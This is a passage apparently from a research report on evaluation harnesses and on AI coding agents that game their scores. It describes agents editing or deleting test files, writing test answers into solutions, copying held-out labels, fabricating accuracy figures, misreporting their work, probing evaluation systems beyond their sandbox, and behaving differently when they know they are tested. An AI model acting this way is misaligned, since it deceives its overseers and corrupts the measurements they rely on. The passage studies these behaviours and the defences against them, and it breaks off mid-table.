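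Zhang and colleagues note that the six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they used SEAL, about half the difference between the two harnesses. They argue that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the harness often matters more than the model. The comparison is suggestive but weak. The harness difference comes from one model and two harnesses, and leading models are bound to have similar scores because they were selected for being at the top. The figures also come from a leaderboard published by Morph, which sells coding tools.

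Larger differences appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with a specialised coding harness and 34 percent with a general one. The scores alone can't show whether the general harness made the model write worse code or sometimes failed to pass finished work to the tests.

Zhang and colleagues want every published agent score to include a description of the harness. For comparisons between models, they accept two designs. One uses the same harness for every model. This gives a clean ranking, but only for that harness, since its design may suit some models better than others. The other tests every model with every harness and reports how much of the variation comes from the models, how much from the harnesses, and how much from particular pairings of the two.

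The ranking of two models can depend on which harness scores each one. Suppose model A scores 46 with the first harness and 55 with the second, while model B scores 50 and 52. B wins with the first harness and A wins with the second. If each developer publishes only its best score, A leads 55 to 52, and readers can't tell from those scores that the order depends on the harness.

### Where the bugs are, and how common they are

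In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied problems that users and developers had reported on GitHub for 57 evaluation harnesses. They used language models, calibrated against human labels, to sort 16,560 reports by cause and by stage of the evaluation. The largest share, 41.4 percent, concerned the stage where a harness connects to models, datasets and judges. The most common causes were missing features, poor documentation and missing input checks, which together accounted for about 62 percent of the reports.

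Scoring errors made up 8.3 percent of the reported harness problems, or roughly 1,400 reports. They were more common in the stage that assesses the model's outputs, where faulty algorithms caused 25.9 percent of the problems and missing checks another 22.5 percent. Most harness problems therefore don't involve calculating the metric, though the calculation is often at fault when the assessment stage goes wrong.

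The 8.3 percent is a share of reports, which include feature requests and questions from users, not the share of harnesses or scores that are wrong. A single bug may have affected anywhere from zero to hundreds of published results. People can report only what they notice. A missing dataset usually stops the program, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a fault in an evaluation may appear only as a small shift in the score. Only 5 of the 57 harnesses could alert users when scores fell between runs.

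None of these sources gives the share of published scores that scoring mistakes have distorted. The nearest figure comes from Liu and colleagues, who found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported results on MassSpecGym in its first year. But their count includes leaked data and tasks that models could solve by shortcuts, and it covers only one benchmark. Singh, Gringras, and Gilda and Gilda described bugs they had come across in their own work, and people are more likely to write about a 33-point error than a 0.3-point one.

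Among the known errors, the strict filter lowered scores, while skipping difficult spectra and recording failures as successes raised them. This collection is too small to show which direction is more common.

Outsiders could estimate how often honest mistakes in evaluation code occur by rescoring a random sample of published results, but they would need the models' outputs. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none came with the individual outputs for the tests behind the claim.

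## What happens when an AI agent can edit the code that scores it?

AI agents that can edit their own scoring code sometimes do, which can raise the score without improving the model. Published estimates of how often agents edit the code range from about one in 400 runs to half of all runs. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted, and some from the models and tasks they chose.

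The highest estimate comes from RewardHackingAgents, a benchmark Atinafu and Cohen published in March 2026. It is also the most direct test, because each agent gets a small pipeline much like the email company's, with a `train_model.py` to improve and an `evaluate.py` that reports one number.

### Two small models and four sets of permissions

The benchmark has three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table of data, recognising objects in small photographs, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agent was one of two open chat models, either TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or a version of Qwen1.5 with 7 billion.

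Each run starts with a fresh copy of the task's code and data. The agent proposes edits to particular files, and a control program applies them and runs the training and evaluation scripts. The control program computes a hash of the evaluator, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. It also logs which files each script opens and whether they contain training or test data. Finally, it compares the reported metric with a reference metric. A changed hash is evidence of tampering, and a training script that opens test files is evidence of leakage. If the two metrics differ but there is no evidence of either, the result counts as inconclusive.

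Atinafu and Cohen repeated the runs under four sets of permissions, which they call trust regimes. In the mutable regime, the agent can edit everything and the training script can read the test data. The second regime locks the evaluator by scoring the model with a clean copy of the code from outside the workspace, so the agent can still edit `evaluate.py` but its edits don't affect the score. The third denies access to the test data, so the training script gets an error if it tries to open a test file. The fourth combines both defences.

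A scripted attacker, which always tried both tampering and leakage, made 120 runs with each language model in each regime. A control agent that edited nothing made another 120. Two unscripted agents shared 240 runs. Their instructions asked them to improve the metric and didn't suggest tampering or reading the test data. That makes 3,840 runs in all, and the success rates were the same for both language models:

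| Regime | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage | Unscripted tampering | Unscripted leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything open | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Test data denied | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both defences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks test the defences rather than the language models. Each defence blocks one route of attack but not the other, as in the email example, where a clean copy of the evaluator exposed every trick except leakage. The paper calculates 95 percent confidence intervals for these results, such as 97 to 100 percent, as if all 120 runs were independent, but repeating a fixed attack 40 times on the same task adds little evidence beyond the first run.

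### What the 50 percent measures

The unscripted result is more striking but much harder to interpret. Atinafu and Cohen count an attempt whenever an agent proposes a patch to the main evaluation script or otherwise changes how the pipeline computes or reports the metric. They would count an agent that changed the email evaluator to accept "Billing." with a full stop. This is broader than their own definition of tampering, which requires that the reported metric no longer reflect the model's performance. "Success" is just as broad, because it means only that nothing blocked the edit, whether or not the score went up.

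Some of the edits clearly inflated the score. Atinafu and Cohen describe "substantial positive shifts" in the reported metric where the evaluator was open, but the paper's text doesn't give the typical size of these shifts or the share of edits that caused one.

The reported 50 percent rate is also suspiciously round. Each of the two unscripted agents made half of the runs, so if one always edited the evaluator and the other never did, the rate would be exactly 50 percent for both language models. If each of the 240 runs instead had an independent 50 percent chance of an edit, exactly 120 edits would occur only about 5 percent of the time. The abstract gives the rate as approximate, so rounding may account for some of this. Even so, if the language models determined whether the evaluator was edited, it would be odd for two of such different sizes to produce edits equally often.

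The text gives no separate rates for the two agents, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, only one of the two agent set-ups edits the evaluator, and the 480 unscripted runs in the open regime are very weak evidence of how often AI agents in general do so.

Both language models date from 2024 and are very small by current standards. A model with 1.1 billion parameters may edit `evaluate.py` just because the file is there, without understanding that this defeats the purpose of the test. The reason for the edit makes no difference to a manager reading the score, but it matters to anyone predicting what a better model would do in the same folder.

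The agent can also patch the workspace copy of `metrics_ref.py`, the script that computes the reference metric. Atinafu and Cohen promise a clean external copy only in the regimes that lock the evaluator. In the open regime, an agent that made both scripts print 0.97 would leave no gap between the two scores. The hash would still show that the evaluator had changed, so the 50 percent figure still holds, but the measured inflation may be wrong.

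In the locked regimes, the control program sets the reported metric equal to the reference metric, so the two agree by construction. The zeros in the table confirm that the lock works, but they don't show that agents stopped trying to edit the evaluator. The abstract describes locking as eliminating tampering attempts, whereas the results section describes successful tampering falling to zero.

The control runs produced no false positives, but this was an easy test to pass because an agent that edits nothing can't change the evaluator's hash. An agent that honestly improved `train_model.py`, or one that repaired a real bug in `evaluate.py`, would have been a more informative control.

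All 11 control runs with unexplained mismatches, 7 with TinyLlama and 4 with Qwen, came from the regime with everything open. If mismatches were equally likely in the regime where only the test data was denied, the probability that all 11 would come from the open regime would be 1 in 2,048. Noise and small differences between copies of the data should have affected both regimes, so something about the open regime probably caused the mismatches.

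The log shows no leakage attempts, but it covers only files opened within the run's own process. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge that it can miss files read by another program that the script starts.

### Capable agents seldom edit the tests

Commercial coding agents edited their tests far less often in a similar set-up. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles. The agent's folder held the problem, a solution file to complete, test cases and the script that ran them, and the agent could edit all four. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten more test cases per problem.

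The agents tested were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table covers the 145 problems with clear specifications.

| Outcome (% of problems) | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2 | 42.1 | 58.6 |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4 | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 0.7 | 20.7 | 0 |
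| Test answers written into the solution | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Test files edited | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Test files deleted | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

Only one run in 435 involved an edit to the test files. In that run, Gemini changed the test script before running it for the last time, but its solution was also correct under the original script. In a few other runs, Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem, which Gabor and colleagues think came from training it to clean up its own temporary files. A hash check would flag all of these runs, even though the reporting error (B) was zero in each, so an evaluator also needs to rescore the solution to find out whether a change to the file affected the result.

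Anthropic's agent instead often wrote programs that handled small cases properly and guessed at large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider these programs undesirable but don't count them as reward hacking, since a partial solution may be an agent's best effort.

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported similarly low rates after using an AI tool to search old evaluation logs from their employer, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, 0.2 percent of the logs contained a solution that succeeded because the agent had disabled some of the program's checks. Another 0.1 percent contained one that succeeded because the agent had looked up a later version of the code. Both figures are lower bounds, since the tool may have missed some cases.

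Despite these low rates, capable models do sometimes edit scoring code. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found models "modifying the tests or scoring code" in its software and AI research tasks. According to NIST, these and similar attempts often succeeded. That finding doesn't include a rate, but it concerns the same kind of work as RewardHackingAgents, with much stronger models. METR had begun using language models to watch for such behaviour without knowing how reliable they were, so in October 2025 it released hand-checked transcripts to test them against (METR, 2025).

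### More exploits when honest work is hard

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of models, testing 13 on longer tasks that resemble an engineer's ordinary work. The four families of tasks cover building data pipelines, searching computer logs, speeding up code and reconstructing damaged records. Each has six steps. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the right answers, and separate rules search the run's logs for exploits. A run can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit, for example if the agent copied the right answer from a file it wasn't meant to use.

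The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8 percent. Tampering with evaluation code or settings is only one of Thaman's six exploit categories, but it was one of the two main ones for o1, o3, o4-mini and R1-Zero. Across all models, the most common exploits were skipping or faking required steps (31 percent) and taking answers from files near the task (24 percent).

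One run by R1-Zero shows that faking a step can come close to tampering. The agent was supposed to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed every automatic check, so the agent did not need to edit the checker.

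Models often treated such shortcuts as ordinary engineering decisions. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72 percent of exploits came with an explicit justification. In one case of tampering, the agent reasoned that adjusting a setting in the speed test to report a larger speed-up was "simpler and more reliable" than rewriting the algorithm.

This explanation fits the pattern across tasks. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model's exploit rate rose, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In chains of several steps, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first that agents can't check for themselves.

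The small individual figures deserve little weight. Thaman's stated design gives about 275 scored observations per model, or roughly 70 per task family. One exploit in 70 would be 1.4 percent, so the 0.4 percent reported for DeepSeek-V3 in one family can't be a simple share of those observations. Some form of averaging may explain it. Thaman also warns against reading much into small differences. The rise on harder tasks is more convincing because all 13 models showed it.

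In EvilGenie, agents cheated more often when there was hardly any honest way to pass. For nine of its problems, the test cases contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex wrote test answers into its solution on four of these nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two, compared with at most 2.1 percent of the clear problems. None of the agents edited the test files. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the increase is large. A bug in an evaluator can therefore give the agent a reason to cheat, as well as misreport the score.

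Some researchers make tasks impossible on purpose, so that any passing solution must be a cheat. NIST describes an experiment of this kind by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, in which some leading models cheated in most cases. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's cheating rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5 and 20.0 percent under two conditions, the lowest rates of any model in the comparison. Rates on impossible tasks measure how often a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly, not how often it cheats in ordinary work.

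The same digest lists two cases in which Mythos Preview changed a scoring system to always return a perfect score. Both came from tests of whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities. They resemble the email company's printed constant, but involve a far more capable model than TinyLlama.

An agent may also be able to reach an evaluator outside its workspace. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and this set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI thinks it could have worked against weaker security.

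### How far the score moves

On a pass-or-fail test, if 0.2 percent of runs pass only because the agent disabled a check, the reported success rate is 0.2 percentage points too high. On CAISI's own set of cybersecurity tasks, the rate was 4.8 points too high because agents could pass by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The scoring code accepted these crashes as passes without the agents having edited it.

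These averages pool the runs of different models, so the error for one model may be much larger. NIST points out that cheating makes comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended. B is larger for the model that cheats more, so it doesn't cancel when the two scores are compared.

The effect can overwhelm the measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR's examples involve extracting hidden tests and answers, not editing the scorer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

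| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Counting a cheating attempt as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors.

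So by detecting the cheating, METR learned that B was large, but it couldn't recover Q unless the model attempted the same tasks honestly. The email company would be in a better position if its evaluator were edited, because it would still have the trained model and could score it with a clean copy of `evaluate.py`.

Closing off shortcuts before the run avoids this problem. Thaman protected the scoring files, limited what agents could read, checked each step and required strict output formats. The exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed correctly barely changed (83.2 to 82.8 percent). This is better evidence for such defences than the zeros in RewardHackingAgents, because the exploit rate could have stayed high. The results also suggest that most agents could do the tasks honestly once the shortcuts were gone.

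### Are stronger models more likely to do it?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In the experiment with impossible tasks that NIST describes, they generally did. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, but it saw no clear relationship between cheating and capability. In the May 2026 version of EvilGenie, which adds models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less as they became more capable. Gabor and colleagues caution that cheating may have shifted to problems harder than EvilGenie's, which would agree with Thaman's results.

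Training also seems to affect how often a model exploits the way it is scored. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the first stage of their training. R1-Zero then learnt mainly by reinforcement learning, while V3 learnt mainly from examples. Thaman found exploits in 13.9 percent of R1-Zero's runs and 0.6 percent of V3's. The models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But a model that learnt from automatic scores could plausibly look for ways to raise them.

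The wording of the task can also change the rate, as METR notes about its own evaluations. That is another reason to want separate results for the two unscripted agents in RewardHackingAgents.

With the newest models, a low rate of taking shortcuts may partly reflect the model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and the shortcut wasn't necessarily an edit to scoring code.

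Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the behaviour changed. Without that information, nobody can convert a cheating rate measured in a benchmark into a rate for a company's own pipeline.

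Fable 5.2 looked unusually honest on most of the other environments that peralice tried. When the automatic grader flagged some of its runs as cheating, peralice first suspected bugs in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed fine. Peralice then found that the descriptions gave numbers slightly different from those in the code, and that the differences materially changed what the solutions did. The model had misreported its work in the summary, a part of the measurement channel that locking `evaluate.py` doesn't protect.

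## Can a score mislead when the evaluator cannot be edited?

A score can mislead even when the evaluator is locked, because an agent can submit high-scoring predictions without building a better model. It can copy the test labels, collect correct answers from the evaluator's error messages, or tune a program on the test rows until it overfits them.

Suppose the email company makes `evaluate.py` read-only but leaves the labels for the 1,000 test emails in the workspace. An agent could write a script that submits the stored label for each email in the label file and uses the model only for other emails. The evaluator would correctly count 1,000 matches and print 1.00, but the model would still route only 80 percent of next year's emails correctly, so B = 0.20. For the same reason, locking the evaluator in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment didn't stop any of the scripted leaks.

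To expose the copying, the company needs test emails whose labels the agent can't read. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) call the score on rows with visible labels the public score and the score on hidden rows the private score. If both sets of rows come from the same source, the private score estimates Q, and the public score minus the private score estimates B, with some random error.

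### Perfect accuracy in ten runs out of ten

Chen and colleagues began with a small pilot using census data on 1,000 people. The agent had to predict which of two income groups each person belonged to. It received 600 rows for training and 200 public rows with their labels, while the researchers withheld 200 private rows. In each round the agent wrote a script, and a separate program ran it and scored its predictions. The agent had no part in the scoring. It then got an automatic message with its public accuracy and a request to improve it. A run ended after ten rounds, or earlier if public accuracy reached 100 percent.

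GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made five runs each. Public accuracy reached 100 percent in all ten runs, while private accuracy averaged about 81 percent. Chance can't explain this 19-point gap, because with 200 private rows it produces a standard deviation of only about 2.8 points. GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 first did so in round 3.6 on average, often after several ordinary attempts.

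One of GPT-5.4's scripts works much like the email example. It trains a respectable combination of decision-tree models, then checks whether the evaluation file has a column of labels. If it does, the script submits those labels as its predictions; otherwise it submits the model's predictions. On a private file without labels, such a script would submit the model's predictions, which would explain why private accuracy stayed ordinary.

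The automatic messages set a target of 95 percent accuracy, far above the 81 percent the models reached on private rows. Honest work was therefore unlikely to satisfy the user, and Thaman had already found, using harder tasks, that agents take more shortcuts in that position.

### Thirty-four tasks and thirteen models

For the main study, Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench from 34 datasets, most of them from Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. Ten tasks use tables, twelve use text and twelve use images. Each task gives the agent a folder with a weak but working program to improve. The instructions state that the public file includes labels, that a hidden evaluator will also compute a private score, and that the agent must not edit the data. They don't say whether the agent may use the public labels. After each round, a simulated user reports the public score and demands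 a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

Thirteen models attempted each of the 34 tasks three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. In 403 of them (30 percent), the agent exploited the public labels at least once. This happened on every task and with every model except Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 did it in 97.1 percent of its runs and GPT-5.3 Codex in 91.2 percent. The average was 61.0 percent for the four GPT models and 27.3 percent for the five Claude models.

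The paper's conclusion gives the total number of exploitative runs as 462, but 403 fits its other figures better. The family averages imply about 249 for GPT and 139 for Claude. A total of 403 would leave about 15 for the DeepSeek and Llama models, which rarely exploited the labels.

GPT models copied the labels into their predictions in 94.1 percent of their exploitative rounds. Claude models added the public rows to the training data in 70.8 percent of theirs. A company might sensibly train on those rows just before launching a model, to use every labeled example, but it could no longer use the same rows to test the model.

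A perfect public score doesn't show how the exploit affected the program. In one task, the agent had to convert written Russian into the words a person would say aloud. Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 1.00 in public and 0.97 in private, so its program was good anyway. In another, the agent had to locate characters on pages of old Japanese script. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1.00 in public but 0.00 in private. Its final program only converted the supplied answers into the required format, so it had nothing to submit for a page without answers. B was 0.03 in the first case and 1.00 in the second.

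### Did stronger agents exploit more?

Chen and colleagues measured capability by ranking the models on each task by their best private score and averaging the ranks. They compared this with the share of each model's runs that exploited the labels. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which often reached a perfect public score early. This ended the run and left them little chance to improve their private scores.

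Capability can't be the whole explanation. The GPT and Claude families had similar average private ranks (0.62 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet the GPT models exploited the labels more than twice as often. Models from one company also share much of their training, so thirteen models from four families provide fewer than thirteen independent observations. The correlation fits the experiment that NIST describes but not AISI's results.

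### How far to trust the judge

The count of 403 depends on two language models that read the agents' code. GPT-5 mini screened every round, and GPT-5.4 examined the rounds it flagged. A run counted as exploitative if at least one of its rounds was confirmed.

To check GPT-5.4, four people labeled a random sample of 216 rounds, including 56 that all four labeled. Their agreement on those 56 had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.754, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 matched the human verdict on 197 of 214 rounds, or 92.1 percent. Of the other 17, it missed exploitation in 15 and wrongly reported it in two. GPT-5 mini may have missed other cases that never reached GPT-5.4.

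False alarms could matter more than one would expect from these numbers, because a 30-round run has thirty chances to produce one. If the judges wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest rounds, they would wrongly flag about 26 percent of honest 30-round runs. They flagged none of the 102 runs by Llama 3.3 70B, so a rate that high is unlikely unless that model's code was unusually easy to judge. The true number of exploitative runs is therefore probably above 403.

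GPT-5.4 also judged its own runs. Since it flagged 97.1 percent of them, favouritism doesn't seem to be a problem.

The definition of exploitation differs between the pilot and the main study. The pilot judge's instructions allowed agents to tune their settings on the public rows, but the main study counts this tuning as exploitation. Such tuning appeared in only 9.6 percent of exploitative rounds, often alongside a more serious form of exploitation, so counting it probably doesn't change the total much.

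Looking only at the gap between public and private scores would be simpler than using the judge, and it works when the gap is 19 points. But some tasks have very few private rows. The Titanic survival task has 45, so an accuracy of 0.80 has a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a small gap could easily be luck.

### What the user writes

The simulated user in the main study was impatient and used many exclamation marks. To test whether this tone mattered, Chen and colleagues varied it in a smaller experiment. Four agents attempted each of three tasks once per tone, giving 12 runs per tone.

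| Pressure | Typical message | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Mean round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Very high | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

When the pressure was raised from low to high, the first exploit came more than 15 rounds earlier. Abuse partly reversed the effect, but this could be noise, since there were 12 runs per row. The main study used the high setting, so its rate of 30 percent may be too high for agents with a more patient user.

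Pressure didn't seem to produce better models either. On the paper's 0-to-1 scale, private performance was 0.92 under low pressure and 0.33 under high pressure. Early exploitation may explain some of this difference, since a perfect public score ended the run. The accompanying text says that medium pressure did best, which contradicts the paper's table.

Chen and colleagues also tested two additions to the instructions, keeping the pressure high. Without any addition, all 12 runs exploited the labels. With an instruction to treat the labels as part of a held-out test set, 9 of 12 still did. With a ban on using the labels "for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction", only 1 of 12 did.

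The milder wording could be read narrowly. On the Japanese script task, Claude Opus 4.6 reread it and decided not to train on the labels, but then copied them into its submission. The ban was harder to get around. On the Russian task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers but dropped the idea after rereading the ban. Its public and private scores were then both 0.97.

An explicit ban is easy to add and clearly worth including, but one exploit in 12 runs is consistent with a true exploit rate of up to about 38 percent. The ban also worked by naming the shortcuts, so the user has to think of them in advance. Moving the labels out of the folder doesn't depend on the ban's wording or the agent's compliance.

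### A read-only scorer that printed the answers

Labels can also leak through error messages, as happened to Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They run an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The app receives a computer transcript of a recording, and the transcript often contains mistakes. The app has to work out which verses the person recited and which words belong to each verse, or reject the recording if it isn't recitation. The researchers had 258 transcripts labelled with the correct answers, including four from recordings that weren't recitation.

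They asked two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, to write this software from scratch. Each agent made three runs, working alone in a keep-or-revert loop for up to an hour or 30 experiments. The agents could edit their own solutions but not the scorer. The score was the sum of three errors, which measured mistakes in finding the verses, splitting the words between them, and rejecting other recordings. Lower was better, and a program that rejected everything scored 2.0.

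In Study 1, Codex had a mean error of 0.0071 and Claude 0.0783, but this elevenfold difference may be misleading. The final Codex programs contained 39, 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude programs contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned its answer. The counts include every six-digit string, the format of the verse numbers, so a few of those in the Codex programs may have had a legitimate use.

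Two features of the set-up made memorising worthwhile. The scorer tested each program on the same recordings the agent used to improve it, and whenever a program failed, the report printed the correct verse numbers. Codex used those numbers in its later experiments. The instructions didn't forbid memorising answers.

The scores were also so low that flaws in the labels mattered. The official answers scored about 0.008 because the labels for two recordings were inconsistent. Two Codex programs scored 0.0061 and 0.0050 by handling those recordings differently. Nobody could tell from the score which program was better at recognising verses.

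Memorising didn't account for all of Codex's lead, however. After 13 experiments, the most any Claude run made, the Codex programs had errors of 0.026 to 0.044, while the Claude programs finished with errors of 0.062 to 0.088. Codex's errors were already about half as large as Claude's, and Codex gained the rest of its lead in the later experiments.

### The same agents with held-out recordings

For Study 2, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes. They held out 107 recordings for scoring the finished programs, leaving 151 for the agents to work with. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports. They told both agents that there were held-out recordings and that memorised answers wouldn't help with them. They also isolated each run from the others.

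One Codex run unexpectedly used the project's shared version history to read the logs of Study 1 and a Claude run's unfinished solution. Twice, Claude runs saved advice to "future runs on this repo" in the agent's long-term memory, though no later run picked it up. The researchers discarded the contaminated runs and tightened the isolation by giving every new run a fresh copy of the folder with no history. Even strict isolation depends on the security of the computers that enforce it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in cybersecurity evaluations gained full administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers in July 2026.

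The Codex programs in Study 2 no longer contained the memorised verse numbers. The table gives the errors for each run. Its last column counts only errors in finding and splitting verses and excludes errors in rejecting other recordings.

| Run | Experiments | Error on the agent's recordings | Held-out error | Held-out error, finding and splitting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
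| Claude 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

On finding and splitting verses, Codex had a mean held-out error of 0.085 and Claude 0.121. The score in Study 1 had therefore exaggerated the difference between them from a factor of perhaps 1.4 to a factor of eleven. Codex's program contained 41 memorised answers, and the researchers had expected its solution to transfer badly. But dismissing the work because of those answers would also have been a mistake, since its basic method turned out to be sound.

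The evidence for that second lesson is limited because the agents wrote new programs for Study 2. Nobody could test the old programs on fresh recordings, since Study 1 had used every recording. The results are therefore evidence that Codex could produce a method that worked on new data, but they don't establish whether its memorising programs would have worked too.

Three runs per agent is also very few. The best Claude run almost tied with the best Codex run and beat the other two Codex runs. If the agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a ranking at least this favourable to Codex one time in five. Codex's results were more consistent, but that is also based on only three programs.

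Because four changes were made at once, we can't tell which one stopped the memorising. The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure", meaning the warning to the agents, but its earlier analysis more carefully attributes the result to all four changes together. Removing the answers from the failure reports could explain much of the improvement, since Codex had been relying on them. An experiment that varied only the warning would show how much it contributed.

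### One recording worth half a point

Codex did worse than Claude on the full held-out score, with a mean error of 0.251 against 0.121. The whole deficit comes from one recording, which the second Codex run mistook for recitation. The held-out set had only two recordings that weren't recitation, so that mistake added 0.5 to the error. The scorer applied its formula correctly, and no agent interfered with it, but the formula gave this one recording more weight than all the differences in finding and splitting verses.

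The same quirk affects the study's most impressive practical result. The best agent-written program had an error score of 0.079 on the held-out recordings, while the app's existing software, which people had spent months improving, had 0.760. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold improvement. But the old software had accepted one of the two recordings it should have rejected. Without the part of the score that counts this mistake, its error was about 0.26, so the new program was only about three times better.

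Even this may slightly overstate the new program's advantage, because the researchers used the held-out scores to choose which program to launch, which tends to favour one that scored well by luck. The advantage is still large, and the old software also benefited from overlap with the test, since people had tuned it on about 20 of the same recordings. The new program now runs in the app, with the old one as a fallback.

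### Tuning without copying

Removing the memorised answers didn't make the two sets of scores match. The first and third Codex runs had errors of about 0.008 on the recordings Codex worked with and about 0.08 on the held-out ones, although their code contained no verse numbers. In those runs, Codex did 20 and 22 experiments on the same 151 recordings and kept whatever changes lowered the error. Some of those changes evidently helped only on those recordings.

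Tuning is a more likely cause of Codex's gap than harder held-out recordings. A collaborator ran another coding tool, Cursor, three times on the same set-up. It did only five to nine experiments per run, and its programs were fairly poor, but all three did better on the held-out recordings than on the ones they had worked with. In the first run, for example, the score was 0.305 on the held-out recordings and 0.388 on the others.

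Codex's extra tuning was mostly wasted rather than harmful. Its second run stopped after eight experiments with an error of 0.045 on its own recordings, while its first run reached 0.008 after 20. On held-out recordings, the two runs' programs had errors of 0.088 and 0.087 in finding and splitting verses. An engineer who watched only the visible score would have thought the first run's program made about one sixth as many errors as the second's, but the two were practically equal on new recitations.

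## How can model quality and reporting quality be measured separately?

When both the model and the evaluator have changed, the simplest way to separate their effects is to score the old and new models with both the old and new evaluators. The comparison needs only saved files and two extra scoring runs. It can't detect leaked test data or show which evaluator is right, so a company also needs fresh data and tests of the evaluator.

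### Crossing two models with two evaluators

Suppose the email company reported an accuracy of 0.80 in spring and 0.90 in autumn. In between, its engineers retrained the model and also edited `evaluate.py`. If they kept both versions of the script and both models' predictions on the same 1,000 test emails, they can fill in the two combinations that nobody has run:

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
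|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.80 | 0.88 |
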